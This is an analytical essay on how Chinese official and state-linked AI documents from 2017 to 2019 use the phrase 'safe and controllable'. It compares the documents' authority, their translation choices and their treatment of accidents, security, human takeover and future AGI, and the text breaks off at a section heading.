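# "Safe and controllable" AI in Chinese official documents, 2017 to 2019

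## The documents, who issued them, and what "safe" and "controllable" can mean in Chinese

"Safe and controllable" (安全可控, *anquan kekong*) is a set phrase in Chinese official writing about technology. Between July 2017 and June 2019, Chinese state bodies, along with institutes and companies close to the state, used it or a close variant in several documents on artificial intelligence (AI). Officials had already used the phrase for computers and networks. In these documents, "AI" mostly meant systems that recognise speech and images, steer vehicles, or support decisions in factories, hospitals and city government, though a few passages discussed AI further in the future.

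It is hard to determine what "safe and controllable" required, because no single English word covers the full meaning of either Chinese term, and the documents range in authority from a cabinet plan to a draft pledge among companies.

### The documents and their authority

Six texts matter most.

- 20 July 2017: the State Council, China's cabinet, releases the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. It had completed the text on 8 July.
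- 12 December 2017: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issues a three-year action plan for the AI industry, covering 2018 to 2020.
- 31 October 2018: the Politburo, the two dozen or so most senior officials of the Communist Party, holds a study session on AI, and state media publish a summary, known as a readout.
- 25 May 2019: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several partners release the fifteen Beijing AI Principles (the Beijing principles).
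- 31 May 2019: the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance publishes a draft Joint Pledge on self-discipline.
- 17 June 2019: an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issues eight Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence (the national principles).

The State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) has the highest formal standing of these documents. In the notice at the front, the cabinet orders all provincial governments and ministries to implement the plan carefully. The plan is an instruction within the state, not a law, so a company would commit no offence by ignoring its sentences on safe and controllable AI. It leaves most of the legislation for later, with a first set of AI laws and regulations due by 2025.

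The industry ministry's action plan ranks one level below the 2017 plan, and Triolo and Kania (2018), in *Translation*, present it as one of several documents that add detail to that plan. It has numerical targets, such as medical imaging systems that detect more than 95 percent of certain common diseases by 2020, and a passage on finding and sharing software vulnerabilities. The word "controllable" does not occur in their English version, so the phrase, though frequent elsewhere, was not universal.

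Lower officials have good reason to pay attention to a Politburo study session, even though it produces no legal text. Cao (2018), in *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges*, reported that Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, presided over the session on AI. The introduction to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the readout, drawing on the scholar Yiyi Lu, explains that experts lecture the members and that the leadership also uses the sessions to signal to lower officials and build consensus.

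A government-created committee, made up mostly of academics, drafted the national principles. The 2017 plan had provided for an implementation office inside the science ministry. According to the note that opens 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2024), a later Chinese-language reprint of the principles, that office created the committee, which drafted the text through an online call for suggestions, expert discussions and consultation. The commentary in New America's *Translation* (2019) of the principles lists seven members, five from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two from the companies JD.com and Megvii. Citing the committee's chairman, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, it dates the committee to March 2019. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, gives February and calls the committee the government's "AI branch", which overstates its status.

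AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in a database of AI policies, classes the text as enacted by the central government and describes the principles as "aspirational". Zhang (2019), in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, cited experts who expected an "instructive framework" for scientists and lawmakers. These descriptions are compatible because a ministry backed the text but the text contains no penalties.

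The industry pledge is weaker still. The introduction to New America's *Translation* (2019) of the pledge calls the alliance "pseudo-official". A research academy under the industry ministry led the group that launched the alliance in October 2017, and its council vice-chairs include Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The pledge was a draft, open for comment until 30 June 2019, and the editors could not tell whether all the members would sign a final version.

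The status of the Beijing principles is the hardest to determine, and it matters because they explicitly mention general AI and superintelligence. The release note under the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) identifies Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as lead drafter and the Beijing Academy as leader of the release. Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance (not the one behind the pledge) endorsed the text the same day. New America dates the release to 28 May, but Xinhua, the state news agency, had already covered it by then. Its report, *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019), credits "leading institutes and companies" and does not present the principles as government policy.

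Writers on Chinese AI commonly describe the Beijing Academy as backed by the science ministry and the Beijing city government. But neither the release note nor Xinhua's report identifies a funder or a supervising body, so they can't be used to judge how much say officials had over the wording. The visible links to the state are the endorsing universities and institutes, which are public bodies, and Zeng, whom Xinhua calls the academy's director and who also sat on the committee that issued the national principles three weeks later. It seems fair to call the Beijing principles "state-linked", but calling them "the Chinese government's position" would claim too much.

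### Anquan: one word for safety and security

*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) explains that 人工智能安全, "AI anquan", covers protection against harm from AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and protection of AI systems from attack. The 2017 plan also uses the word in its terms for national security, cybersecurity and food safety. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference's *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines (2019)*, from August 2019, has "security" in its English title and covers software bugs, hackers, algorithmic bias and unemployment.

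A translator into English has to choose between meanings that a writer of Chinese can leave open. The standard English version of the 2017 plan is *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), and the Chinese original is *新一代人工智能发展规划* (国务院, the State Council, 2017). *Full Translation* renders the same Chinese word in two different ways.

| Part of the 2017 plan | Chinese | English translation |
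|---|---|---|
| I, on new challenges | 安全、可靠、可控发展 | "safe, reliable, and controllable development" |
| II.4, on applications | 应用上安全可控 | "applications are secure and controllable" |
| V.4, on supervision | 安全可控范围内 | "the sphere of secure and controllable" |
| V.1, on global governance | 安全监管 | "safety supervision" |
| V.4, heading | 安全监管 | "security supervision" |

The Chinese does not support the distinction a reader of the English might draw, that the State Council wanted AI's development to be free of accidents and its applications to be secure against attackers. The first passage differs from the next two in form, since Part I lists three separate adjectives while the others use the four-character set phrase. The translators may have written "secure and controllable" because it was already a familiar English rendering of the phrase in Chinese cyber policy. That does not explain why they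 translated 安全监管 as "safety supervision" in one place and "security supervision" in another.

DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of the national principles shows the same ambiguity more openly, with "safe/secure" in the preamble and "secure/safe" in the heading of the fifth principle. The English versions still differ on a phrase the committee reused from the 2017 plan, 安全评估和管控能力. The plan's translation has "security assessment and control capabilities", and DigiChina's translation of the principles has "security assessment and management capabilities". The English text in China Daily, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), has "safety assessment and control capacities". Any argument that rests on the English word "safety" or "security" in these documents therefore needs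 checking against the Chinese, though the Chinese usually won't settle which of the two is meant.

### Kekong: controllable by whom?

*Kekong* (可控) combines *ke*, "can", with *kong*, "control". Like the English "controllable", it doesn't specify who has control. An English-speaking engineer will probably think of the person operating the system, while a Chinese official might think of a regulator, a ministry or the country as a whole.

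The documents also differ on what should be under control. In Part I of the 2017 plan, the adjectives describe the development of AI, and in II.4 they describe its applications. V.4 refers to development again, and the Chinese includes a verb, 规制 ("to regulate"), that the English translation omits. A closer version would be "ensure that regulation keeps the development of AI within a safe and controllable range". That sounds like government control over a field of technology rather than an operator's control over a machine. In the national principles, "controllability" is a property that AI systems should have more of. Only the industry pledge specifies a controller in the same article as the set phrase. It requires that humans be able to supervise the system and take it over promptly.

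### One system, five failures

In its 2017 plan, the State Council asked for intelligent command and control of traffic. In a city that complied, cameras and road sensors could feed a model that sets the traffic lights, while staff watch from a control room and a public app shows closures and delays.

Suppose the designers trained the model only on data from ordinary days. On the night of a flood, it mistakes an empty underpass for a clear road and sends cars into the water. Nobody intended harm, so this is a failure of *anquan* in the sense of safety. It is also a failure of reliability. It is not necessarily a failure of *kekong*, because if the staff notice and switch the lights to manual, they had control of the system all along.

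An intruder could send cars into the same underpass by feeding the model false sensor readings. The damage would be the same, but this would be a failure of *anquan* in the sense of security. It would also be a failure of *kekong*, because the intruder would control the traffic lights during the attack.

If the system's foreign supplier stops sending updates, perhaps on its own government's orders, the lights may work well for months, and an engineer who tested the software that same day would find nothing wrong. But the people who depend on the system can no longer maintain it, so it is less safe in the sense of *anquan* as national security, and less controllable (*kekong*) by the city or the country.

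If the staff cannot override the model, that is a failure of *kekong* in its narrowest sense, human control of a running machine, even when the model sets every light correctly. It also becomes a failure of *anquan*, in the sense of safety, once the model makes a mistake that nobody can stop.

The app might also publish something the state forbids, such as the closures around a protest. In official usage, this can be a failure of *anquan*, in the sense of political or information security, and of *kekong*, in the sense that the authorities control what the public sees, even if every figure is accurate and the traffic flows. This reading is plausible because Concordia AI found in 2024 that several influential Chinese industry associations with projects on AI safety and security worked mainly on content and data security.

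These problems also need different remedies. A domestic supplier removes the risk of a foreign cut-off but doesn't make the model any better at dealing with floods. A manual override would help on the night of the flood, but it also gives an intruder one more thing to take over. So a city could satisfy one official's idea of safe and controllable AI and fail another's.

### Accidents, misuse and more capable AI

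Western writing on AI safety in these years often concentrated on cases like the flooded underpass. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, most of them then at Google or OpenAI, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They described five ways this can happen. A system may damage something its designers forgot to mention, score well on its stated goal in a way they did not intend, behave badly because checking its work often enough is impractical, try a dangerous action while learning, or meet conditions unlike those of its training, as the traffic model did. The accident framing is the view of AI safety that centres on such unintended harm. The paper lists security against attackers and the abuse of AI to hurt people as related problems outside its main subject.

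Misuse means that someone deliberately uses a system to cause harm, even though it works as designed. A traffic official who tracks a former partner through the city's cameras misuses the system, and making the model more accurate would not prevent it. The English translation of the national principles can also mislead here, because it has "misuse" where the Chinese has 误用, which means mistaken use. The committee used 滥用 for abuse and 恶用 for malicious use.

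Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks humans can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all of them. The Beijing principles use both terms without defining them. The 2017 plan may also refer to AGI, since its list of research topics includes 通用人工智能数学模型与理论. The first six characters are now the usual Chinese term for AGI, but Creemers and colleagues translated the phrase as "common AI data models and theories". The grammar allows either "general mathematical models for AI" or "mathematical models of general AI", so the phrase is weak evidence either way.

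### Four readings

The phrase "safe and controllable" is broad enough to allow four readings worth testing. First, officials may have wanted AI that would protect the state and not leave China dependent on foreign suppliers. Second, they may have meant the phrase as engineers would, to describe systems that work as intended and that operators can correct. Third, they may have been concerned that people could lose control of AI much more capable than any that existed at the time. Fourth, the phrase may have been customary official wording that obliged hardly anyone to do anything.

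## What the 2017 plan and the 2018 Politburo session say about risk

The 2017 plan is the oldest of the six documents, and later ones borrow its wording. The State Council put the plan's remarks on risk in a paragraph of the opening, a few clauses among the requirements and targets, and two of the six "guarantee measures" near the end.

### The opening and the targets

The first four paragraphs of Part I, which describes China's situation, cover the new stage of the technology, international competition, economic growth and public services. The fifth covers risk. The State Council calls AI a disruptive technology that may bring four problems: changes in the structure of employment, shocks to law and social ethics, violations of privacy, and challenges to the norms of international relations. (Creemers and colleagues translate the second as "legal and social theories", but 社会伦理 means social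 ethics.) The State Council expects effects on government, economic security, social stability and global governance, and ends the paragraph by calling for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development.

AI could cause all four problems while working as intended. For example, a translation program could put interpreters out of work, and a camera network could record where everybody goes. The list doesn't include the accidents that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei, Olah et al.) had described a year earlier, though the general term "safety risks" (安全风险) in the same paragraph could cover them.

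The 2017 plan describes AI as a way to maintain social stability as well as a risk to it. One paragraph earlier, the State Council predicts that AI will detect changes in "group cognition" and psychology in good time, and will play an irreplaceable role in keeping society stable. Using AI to help the state keep order fits a reading of "controllable" as control by the state, but the plan doesn't draw that connection.

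Part II, which sets out the general requirements, gives risk more prominence than the English translation suggests. Its paragraph on guiding ideology includes the clause 前瞻应对风险挑战, "respond to risks and challenges with foresight", which the translators left out. Further on, Part II gives companies the main say over technical choices and lists security precautions and ethical rules among the government's jobs. It then sets three aims for China: to be ahead in theory, to hold the "commanding heights" in technology and, last, to keep applications "safe and controllable".

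The targets follow the same pattern, with rules as the last item at each date.

| Deadline | Core AI industry | China's standing | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | in step with the most advanced countries | first ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | world-leading in some technologies and applications | first system of laws, ethical norms and policies; "AI security assessment and control capabilities" |
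| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan | the world's primary AI innovation centre | a more complete system of laws, ethical norms and policies |

The Chinese word for "control" in the 2025 target is 管控 (*guankong*), which means to administer and control. It refers to something an authority does, whereas *kekong* describes something that can be controlled. The target therefore seems to describe what regulators should be able to do, and a company could not test its product against it. It also includes no number, unlike the targets for industry.

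### Law, emergencies and "robot alienation"

V.1, the first guarantee measure, covers law and ethics. The State Council asks for research on civil and criminal liability, privacy, property and information security, and for a system of traceability and accountability. It also wants the law to settle AI's 法律主体, or "legal subject". The English translation has "the main body of AI", which hides the legal term. The term may refer only to the person or company responsible when an AI system does harm, but the wording doesn't rule out that the system itself could hold rights and duties.

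The State Council wants safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots first, and wants them soon. It says the rules will lay a legal foundation for applying the technology rapidly. A carmaker that doesn't know who pays after a crash may hold back its cars, so a clear rule can speed up deployment as well as protect pedestrians.

The same measure calls for assessments of AI's potential hazards and benefits, and for "solutions for emergencies in complex AI scenarios". Those emergencies are more likely to be accidents such as a pile-up of driverless cars than catastrophes, because elsewhere the plan uses 复杂场景 ("complex scenarios") for road traffic and for cluttered surroundings that a sensor has to interpret. The State Council gives no example, so this reading is not certain.

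V.1 ends with international cooperation. China is to strengthen research on major problems common to all countries, "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". The plan uses the term "robot alienation" (机器人异化) once and does not define it.

机器人 means "robot", and in the plan it refers mostly to physical machines in factories, homes, space and the sea. 异化 (*yihua*) literally means turning into something different or alien. It is also the standard Chinese translation of Marx's "alienation", in which people's own products come to confront them as a hostile power. So "robot alienation" could mean that robots depart from what their makers intended, perhaps to the point of turning on them. It could also mean that robots estrange people from their work, from one another or from themselves. Chinese philosophers write about AI in this second sense. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation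 of Human Beings*, for example, Sun (2022) calls for new theories of alienation and connects the risk with human freedom and development.

The grammar slightly favours the first meaning, because the robots are most naturally read as the thing that changes. The context also favours it, since "safety supervision" comes right after the phrase. But the drafters could have used 失控 (*shikong*), an ordinary Chinese word for loss of control, and it does not occur anywhere in the plan. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a centre for international security at Tsinghua University, reports that Chinese writing has no established definition of that word for AI either. The glossary distinguishes between a machine that no longer works according to its rules or people's wishes and people who can no longer direct the machine, and "robot alienation"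 could cover both of these or neither.

Where the phrase appears, the State Council asks only for research and doesn't name a ministry, a deadline or a budget. The phrase is some evidence that at least one drafter had considered robot failures more fundamental than a faulty sensor. But it consists of two undefined words, which is too little to justify translating it as "loss of control" and citing it as Chinese policy on superintelligence.

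### The supervision and evaluation system

V.4 comes closest to explaining how officials would keep AI safe and controllable. In the order of the Chinese text, the State Council wants ministries to:

1. study AI's effects on national security and the protection of secrets, and set up monitoring that gives early warning
2. forecast and follow the development of the technology
3. assess and prevent risks, with a near-term focus on employment and a long-term focus on social ethics, so that AI's development stays within a safe and controllable range
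4. build an open and transparent system of supervision that covers algorithm design, product development and use
5. encourage self-discipline in companies, and punish abuse of data, violations of privacy and breaches of ethics more severely
6. strengthen the cybersecurity of AI products and systems
7. develop tests and indicators, build a test platform that works across different fields, and promote security certification.

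The English version of the supervision system is hard to follow. In Chinese, the system gives equal weight to two layers, accountability for design and supervision of applications. In the case of the flooded underpass, the company that trained the traffic model only on ordinary days would answer for the design. Regulators would separately watch how the city used the model, for instance whether it kept enough staff in the control room. The State Council did not say which regulator would supervise applications.

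The tests are meant to examine a system's complexity, riskiness, uncertainty and potential economic impact, along with its interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why it produces its results. Part III adds a platform with standard test data and tools for evaluating the security of algorithms. Much of this would be familiar to an engineer, and it is the plan's best support for the engineering reading. In V.3, however, the State Council names the principles for technical standards as security, availability, interoperability and traceability. The omission of controllability counts against the engineering reading, because this would be the obvious place to require it if it were a measurable property of a machine.

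The 2017 plan's sentence on employment and social ethics matters most for any claim about what worried the State Council, because it ranks the plan's concerns. The plan follows up on employment, the near-term concern, with a whole measure (V.5) on training workers, including help for people who lose their jobs to AI. It is vaguer about social ethics, the long-term concern. That term could cover relations between people and very capable machines, but the plan does not apply it to them, and it does not name superintelligence as a risk in either the near or the long term.

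The plan's research goals include machines that match or outdo people. The State Council wants sensing beyond human ability, and "hybrid enhanced intelligence" whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed" human levels. Hybrid here means people and machines working together, with "the human in the loop", so the plan is not calling for an independent superintelligence. Still, it mentions exceeding human intelligence here without attaching a warning.

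### How much of the plan concerns risk

The opening paragraph on risk, together with V.1 and V.4, makes up roughly 1,000 of the plan's 20,000 or so Chinese characters, or about 5 percent. Including the retraining of workers, the test platforms and various short clauses would still bring the share to less than a tenth. Part III, by far the longest part, has six "focus tasks": research, industry, public services, military-civilian integration, infrastructure and major science projects. All six are about building or using AI. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) begins its summary of the strategy with world leadership by 2030 and a trillion-yuan industry, which matches the plan's own emphasis.

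The State Council also treats defence as an area for growth. It wants AI to support military command, war-gaming and equipment, and the section on this contains no warning about risk. V.4 doesn't mention military systems. "National security" (国家安全) occurs eight times in the Chinese text, and V.4 is the only place where it is something that AI itself might affect. Elsewhere it is mostly a reason to develop AI or something AI will strengthen.

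The small share of the plan's text given to risk doesn't prove that officials cared little about it, because most of any development plan is about development. The plan's translators differed somewhat in emphasis in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), a three-part analysis published alongside the translation. Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa and thought that several phrases were there only "to soothe ruffled feathers" among officials who had to agree on the text. He didn't identify those phrases, so his remark isn't grounds for dismissing "safe and controllable". He also warned that drafting such a plan uses up real political capital. Triolo and Webster found the plan's attention to regulation, law and ethics "uncommonly foresighted".

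Triolo and Webster also thought that the science ministry and its allies had driven the plan. This fits the plan's final part, which puts a leading group on science and technology reform in charge of coordination, including work on AI law. A separate and sometimes competing group oversaw the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. If Triolo and Webster were right, science administrators probably had more influence over the risk passages than officials responsible for online security, though other ministries would have had a chance to add wording.

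### The action plan of December 2017

The industry ministry's three-year action plan is dated 12 December 2017 and came out two days later. MIT Technology Review's *China Has a New Three-Year Plan to Rule AI* (2017) described the plan as a vision for a new Chinese economy. Most of the plan concerns products such as cars, drones, sensors and chips, and security is the last item under the last of its four main tasks.

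The ministry adds practical measures there. In New America's translation, companies are to work on finding vulnerabilities, testing security, detecting attacks and responding to emergencies, with smart cars and smart homes as the main examples. They are also to build shared collections of known vulnerabilities, risks and past cases. The ministry wanted the framework of an "AI security prevention and control system" and a first platform for sharing threat information in place by 2020. Here *anquan* means protection against attackers, and the English translators reasonably headed the item "Cybersecurity systems".

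Elsewhere in the action plan, the ministry asks for products that work reliably. It wants a system for evaluating the reliability and safety of important AI products, and an independent pilot platform for testing them by 2020. It also wants devices with intelligent control to get better at handling "complex, unexpected, and extreme conditions". Engineers call this robustness, which means that a system keeps working correctly when conditions differ from those it was built for, or when someone tampers with it. The ministry also wants consumer drones to stay out of restricted airspace automatically by 2020. This would build the authorities' control into the drone, and the owner might well experience that as a loss of control.

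The industry ministry didn't mention job losses or ethics, the State Council's two priorities, although it asked for research on AI policy and law. This may be because employment was not the ministry's responsibility. Even so, the first detailed follow-up to the 2017 plan narrowed *anquan* to cybersecurity and product testing.

### Xi Jinping's remarks in October 2018

The Politburo devoted its ninth study session of that term, on 31 October 2018, to AI. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University who sat on the advisory committee for the 2017 plan, gave the lecture. The readout summarises Xi's speech but not Gao's lecture. Almost all of the speech concerned growth and competition. Xi called AI an important way for China to gain the initiative in global technological competition, urged scientists to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier, and wanted core AI technologies "firmly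 grasped in our own hands".

The account of the 2018 Politburo session covers risk near the end, after passages on health care, smart cities and public security. In New America's translation, Xi called for analyzing and preventing potential risks in AI's development, safeguarding "the interests of the people and national security", and ensuring that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". The opening of the 2017 plan uses the same three adjectives, with *anquan* translated as "safe" instead of "secure". Xi then called for research on legal, ethical and social issues in nearly the same words as section V.1 of the plan. An official who knew the plan would have heard Xi endorse it and add little new policy.

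But the context of the phrase had changed. In the plan's opening, it followed a list of problems with jobs, law, ethics, privacy and international relations, and the plan mentioned national security as a risk only in V.4. Xi put national security in the same sentence as the phrase, and the readout doesn't mention job losses, privacy or robot alienation. His sentence is the strongest support in either text for reading the phrase as a reference to state security, but it is only one sentence in a news agency's summary, and it lists the people's interests first. The demand to hold core technologies in China's own hands comes much earlier in the speech, in a passage about innovation, and the readout doesn't connect it to "controllable".

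## What the two sets of 2019 principles say about control and future AI

Xi's 2018 remarks were as vague about the meaning of "controllable" as the 2017 plan. Between 25 May and 17 June 2019, three groups of researchers, institutes and companies were more specific, listing properties that an AI system should have, including controllability or human takeover. Two of the groups also wrote a sentence about AI more advanced than any that existed.

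### The Beijing principles

The drafters sorted their fifteen principles into three parts.

- Research and development (seven): Do Good, For Humanity, Be Responsible, Control Risks, Be Ethical, Be Diverse and Inclusive, Open and Share.
- Use (three): Use Wisely and Properly, Informed-consent, Education and Training.
- Governance (five): Optimizing Employment, Harmony and Cooperation, Adaptation and Moderation, Subdivision and Implementation, Long-term Planning.

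The academy published its own English version. The blog notes *Beijing's AI Principles* (greentfrapp, 2019), made from the Chinese, report no significant difference between the two versions except for some mistranslations, which they don't list. This is weak evidence that the versions match, but because the English comes from the issuers, its choices between "safety" and "security" are better evidence of the intended meaning than an outside translator's would be.

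The principle closest to "safe and controllable" is "Control Risks" in the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. It calls for continuous work on the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems to ensure the security of data, the safety and security of the system itself, and the safety of the environment around it. None of the other five documents separates the senses of *anquan* this clearly.

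In the city with the AI traffic lights, data security would mean nobody steals the camera footage. The safety and security of the system would mean the model doesn't break down and an intruder can't feed it false readings. The safety of the environment would mean no driver ends up in the flooded underpass. These headings don't easily cover a foreign supplier that stops sending updates or an app that publishes something the state forbids.

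"Control Risks" makes controllability a property of the machine but doesn't specify who controls it. Two of the principles on use partly address this. Under "Use Wisely and Properly", users should know enough to make a system "operate according to its design", so control depends partly on the operator's skill. Under "Informed-consent", people should be able to revoke their data or a service when something unexpected happens, which gives those affected by a system a little control.

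"Harmony and Cooperation" calls for cooperation across organisations, regions and the world to avoid a "malicious AI race". "Malicious" is an odd word for a race, which has no intentions. The phrase may reflect 恶性竞争, an ordinary Chinese term for cut-throat competition, in which 恶性 is closer to "vicious" than to "malicious". The principle doesn't specify whether the competitors are companies or countries. If they are countries, the clause fits awkwardly with the State Council's 2017 plan, which opens with the aim of building a first-mover advantage for China.

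### Augmented, general and super

"Long-term Planning", the last of the fifteen principles, encourages continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". It also includes a call for "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature. It does not assign the research to anyone or give a date or budget.

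The references to AGI and superintelligence are both clear. The text gives the full term for AGI followed by the abbreviation, so it has none of the ambiguity of the 2017 plan's phrase about mathematical models. The usual Chinese term for superintelligence, 超级智能, appears in the 2017 plan only within 超级智能计算, in an item about computing centres. There it describes very powerful computing for AI, not a superintelligent machine.

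"Augmented Intelligence" is harder to interpret. In English it usually means software that helps people think, such as a program that marks suspicious spots on a scan for a doctor, which seems out of place beside superintelligence in a list of long-term risks. The Chinese term is most likely 增强智能, in which 增强 means "to strengthen" or "to enhance". The State Council's 2017 plan used this term for people and machines working together, and listed coordination between brains and machines among the research topics. If the Beijing principles use the term in the same way, it refers to people whose abilities machines have extended.

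But 增强智能 could also mean AI that is stronger than today's. The order of the list supports this meaning, since augmented, general and super look like steps of increasing capability. The plan's usage still seems the better guide, because it comes from an official text that the drafters surely knew. The rest of the clause refers to AGI and superintelligence in either case.

### The national principles

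The science ministry's expert committee addressed its eight principles to all "parties related to AI development": harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance.

Much of the preamble comes from the 2017 plan, with some cuts. The State Council listed five new features of AI: deep learning, cross-domain integration, human-machine cooperation, open swarm intelligence and 自主操控 (roughly "autonomous operation"). The Chinese text from the expert committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) keeps only the middle three. The committee may just have wanted a shorter sentence, but its cuts included autonomous operation, the feature that bears most directly on control.

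The preamble also says AI should be safe, reliable and controllable (安全可靠可控). The note introducing the Chinese text puts "controllable" before "reliable". Whoever wrote the note evidently didn't think the order mattered, so we shouldn't draw conclusions from it.

Principle V is headed "safe and controllable". Under it, AI systems should "continuously improve" four properties and "gradually achieve" four more. It lists another two under the safety of systems. The committee does not define any of the ten, so the table gives their ordinary meanings, applied to the traffic system.

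| Property | Chinese | What it would mean for the traffic system |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 透明性 | The city can find out what data and rules the model uses |
| Explainability | 可解释性 | Staff can learn why the model sent cars into the underpass |
| Reliability | 可靠性 | The lights work correctly day after day |
| Controllability | 可控性 | Somebody can direct, correct or stop the model |
| Auditability | 可审核 | An examiner can check the system and its records against the rules |
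| Supervisability | 可监督 | Staff or officials can watch what the model does as it runs |
| Traceability | 可追溯 | Investigators can follow a wrong signal back to its source |
| Trustworthiness | 可信赖 | People have good reason to rely on the system |
| Robustness | 鲁棒性 | The model copes with a flood, although it learned from ordinary days |
| Resistance to interference | 抗干扰性 | The model copes with noisy or false sensor readings |

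Most of these properties would help an engineer or inspector understand a system or keep it working. Only controllability directly concerns changing what the system does. Even if nobody could override the lights, staff could watch the model send cars into the water, and investigators could later trace the error to the training data. The committee therefore treats control as one of several properties under the heading.

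The verbs make the principle easy to satisfy, because a company whose system nobody could audit in 2019 could still claim to be moving "gradually" towards auditability. But the list also fills a gap in the 2017 plan, which left controllability out of its principles for technical standards. The committee made controllability a property of AI systems and used 鲁棒性, a technical term that imitates the sound of the English "robust" and does not appear in the plan.

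The two English versions translate the last property in the table differently. New America's has "tamper-resistance", which suggests an attacker. The one from the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence has "anti-interference performance", which is closer to the Chinese. Engineers use 抗干扰 for resistance to electrical noise as well as to deliberate jamming, so fog on a camera lens could count as interference. The committee used 篡改, the ordinary word for tampering, in principle IV about personal information, but not here. "Tamper-resistance" therefore makes principle V sound more concerned with security than it is in Chinese.

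The closing words of principle V, 形成人工智能安全评估和管控能力 ("build the capacity for AI safety assessment and management"), exactly repeat the end of the 2017 plan's target for 2025. The committee dropped the deadline and moved the words from a list of national goals to a principle for everyone involved in AI, without saying who should build this capacity. The word 管控 ("management") still refers to something an authority does. In principle V, "safe and controllable" therefore covers both the properties of machines and the powers of administrators.

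Li Renhan, a committee member from Shanghai University, also connected control with regulators. The day after the release, Zhang quoted him as saying that "AI is not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think". Li added that regulation and supervision should steer AI in the right direction and leave room for growth. He was describing control over a technology's development, much as the State Council had in section V.4 of the plan.

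The eight principles omit some of the State Council's concerns. They don't mention employment, which the 2017 plan made its near-term priority, although the Beijing principles ask for caution about applications that could affect many jobs. The eight principles also don't mention national security, which Xi had put in the same sentence as "controllable" eight months earlier. Principle I comes closest, making 社会安全 ("societal security") a premise of AI development.

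### "More advanced AI"

The committee addresses future AI in the last sentence of principle VIII, on agile governance. New America translates it as a call to "research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" and to ensure that AI always develops in a direction "beneficial to society".

The Chinese differs in two small ways. 更高级人工智能 means "more advanced AI", without suggesting a steady increase, and the beneficiary is 人类, "humanity", rather than society. The committee doesn't say what the AI would be more advanced than, so the term could include superintelligence or just a slightly better translation program.

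The sentence closely resembles "Long-term Planning". Both call for continuing research on potential risks and end with the aim that AI should always be beneficial. The main difference is that the Beijing AI Principles name AGI and superintelligence, while the committee's principles use a general term that covers both.

The committee put future AI under agile governance, three principles after "safe and controllable". The Beijing principles likewise put "Control Risks" under research and "Long-term Planning" under governance. Citing "safe and controllable" as a statement about superintelligence therefore combines two ideas that both documents place under separate principles.

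### The industry pledge

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published its draft six days after the Beijing principles. Article 5 has the set phrase as its heading and is the most practical of the three passages on control. In New America's translation, companies and institutes that sign the pledge are to:

- keep their AI systems running safely, reliably and controllably throughout their lifecycle
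- evaluate the systems' safety and potential risks
- keep improving maturity, robustness and "anti-tampering capabilities"
- ensure that humans can supervise a system and promptly take it over, to avoid the effects of "loss of system control".

"Loss of system control" in article 5 seems to mean a more ordinary failure than machines escaping human direction for good, because the remedy is a prompt takeover. A takeover works when a person can notice the problem and still act, as when a driver grabs the wheel or the city's staff switch the lights to manual. It would be a weak safeguard against a system that could resist it, and article 5 doesn't mention such a system.

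"Anti-tampering" may have the same problem as "tamper-resistance" in the national principles. New America published both translations on 17 June, and the two terms may be translations of the same Chinese word.

In article 11, the alliance wants to make "security and controllability" more measurable and to build ways of assessing it. Neither set of principles treats security and controllability so plainly as something to test. In article 14, signatories promise more research on the potential risks of AI development but don't mention more advanced AI. Article 1 comes closest to a long-term concern, saying that AI must not weaken or replace "humanity's position". The alliance doesn't explain whether that means people's jobs, their authority over machines or something larger.

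The three texts compare as follows.

| Text | What is to be controlled | By what means | Over what time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing principles, 25 May | AI systems, to protect data, the systems themselves and their surroundings | More mature, robust, reliable and controllable systems; traceable and auditable design; competent users | Continuous work on systems; separately, research on AGI and superintelligence, with no dates |
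| Industry pledge (draft), 31 May | Individual AI systems in operation | Risk evaluation, human supervision and prompt takeover; measurement of controllability | The lifecycle of each system; continuing research on risks, with no mention of more advanced AI |
| National principles, 17 June | AI systems, and risks from the development of AI | Ten properties of systems; assessment and management by an unnamed party; accountability | "Gradually", over the life cycle of products; separately, research on "more advanced AI", with no dates |

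None of the three texts mentions national security or dependence on foreign suppliers.

### The drafters and the dates

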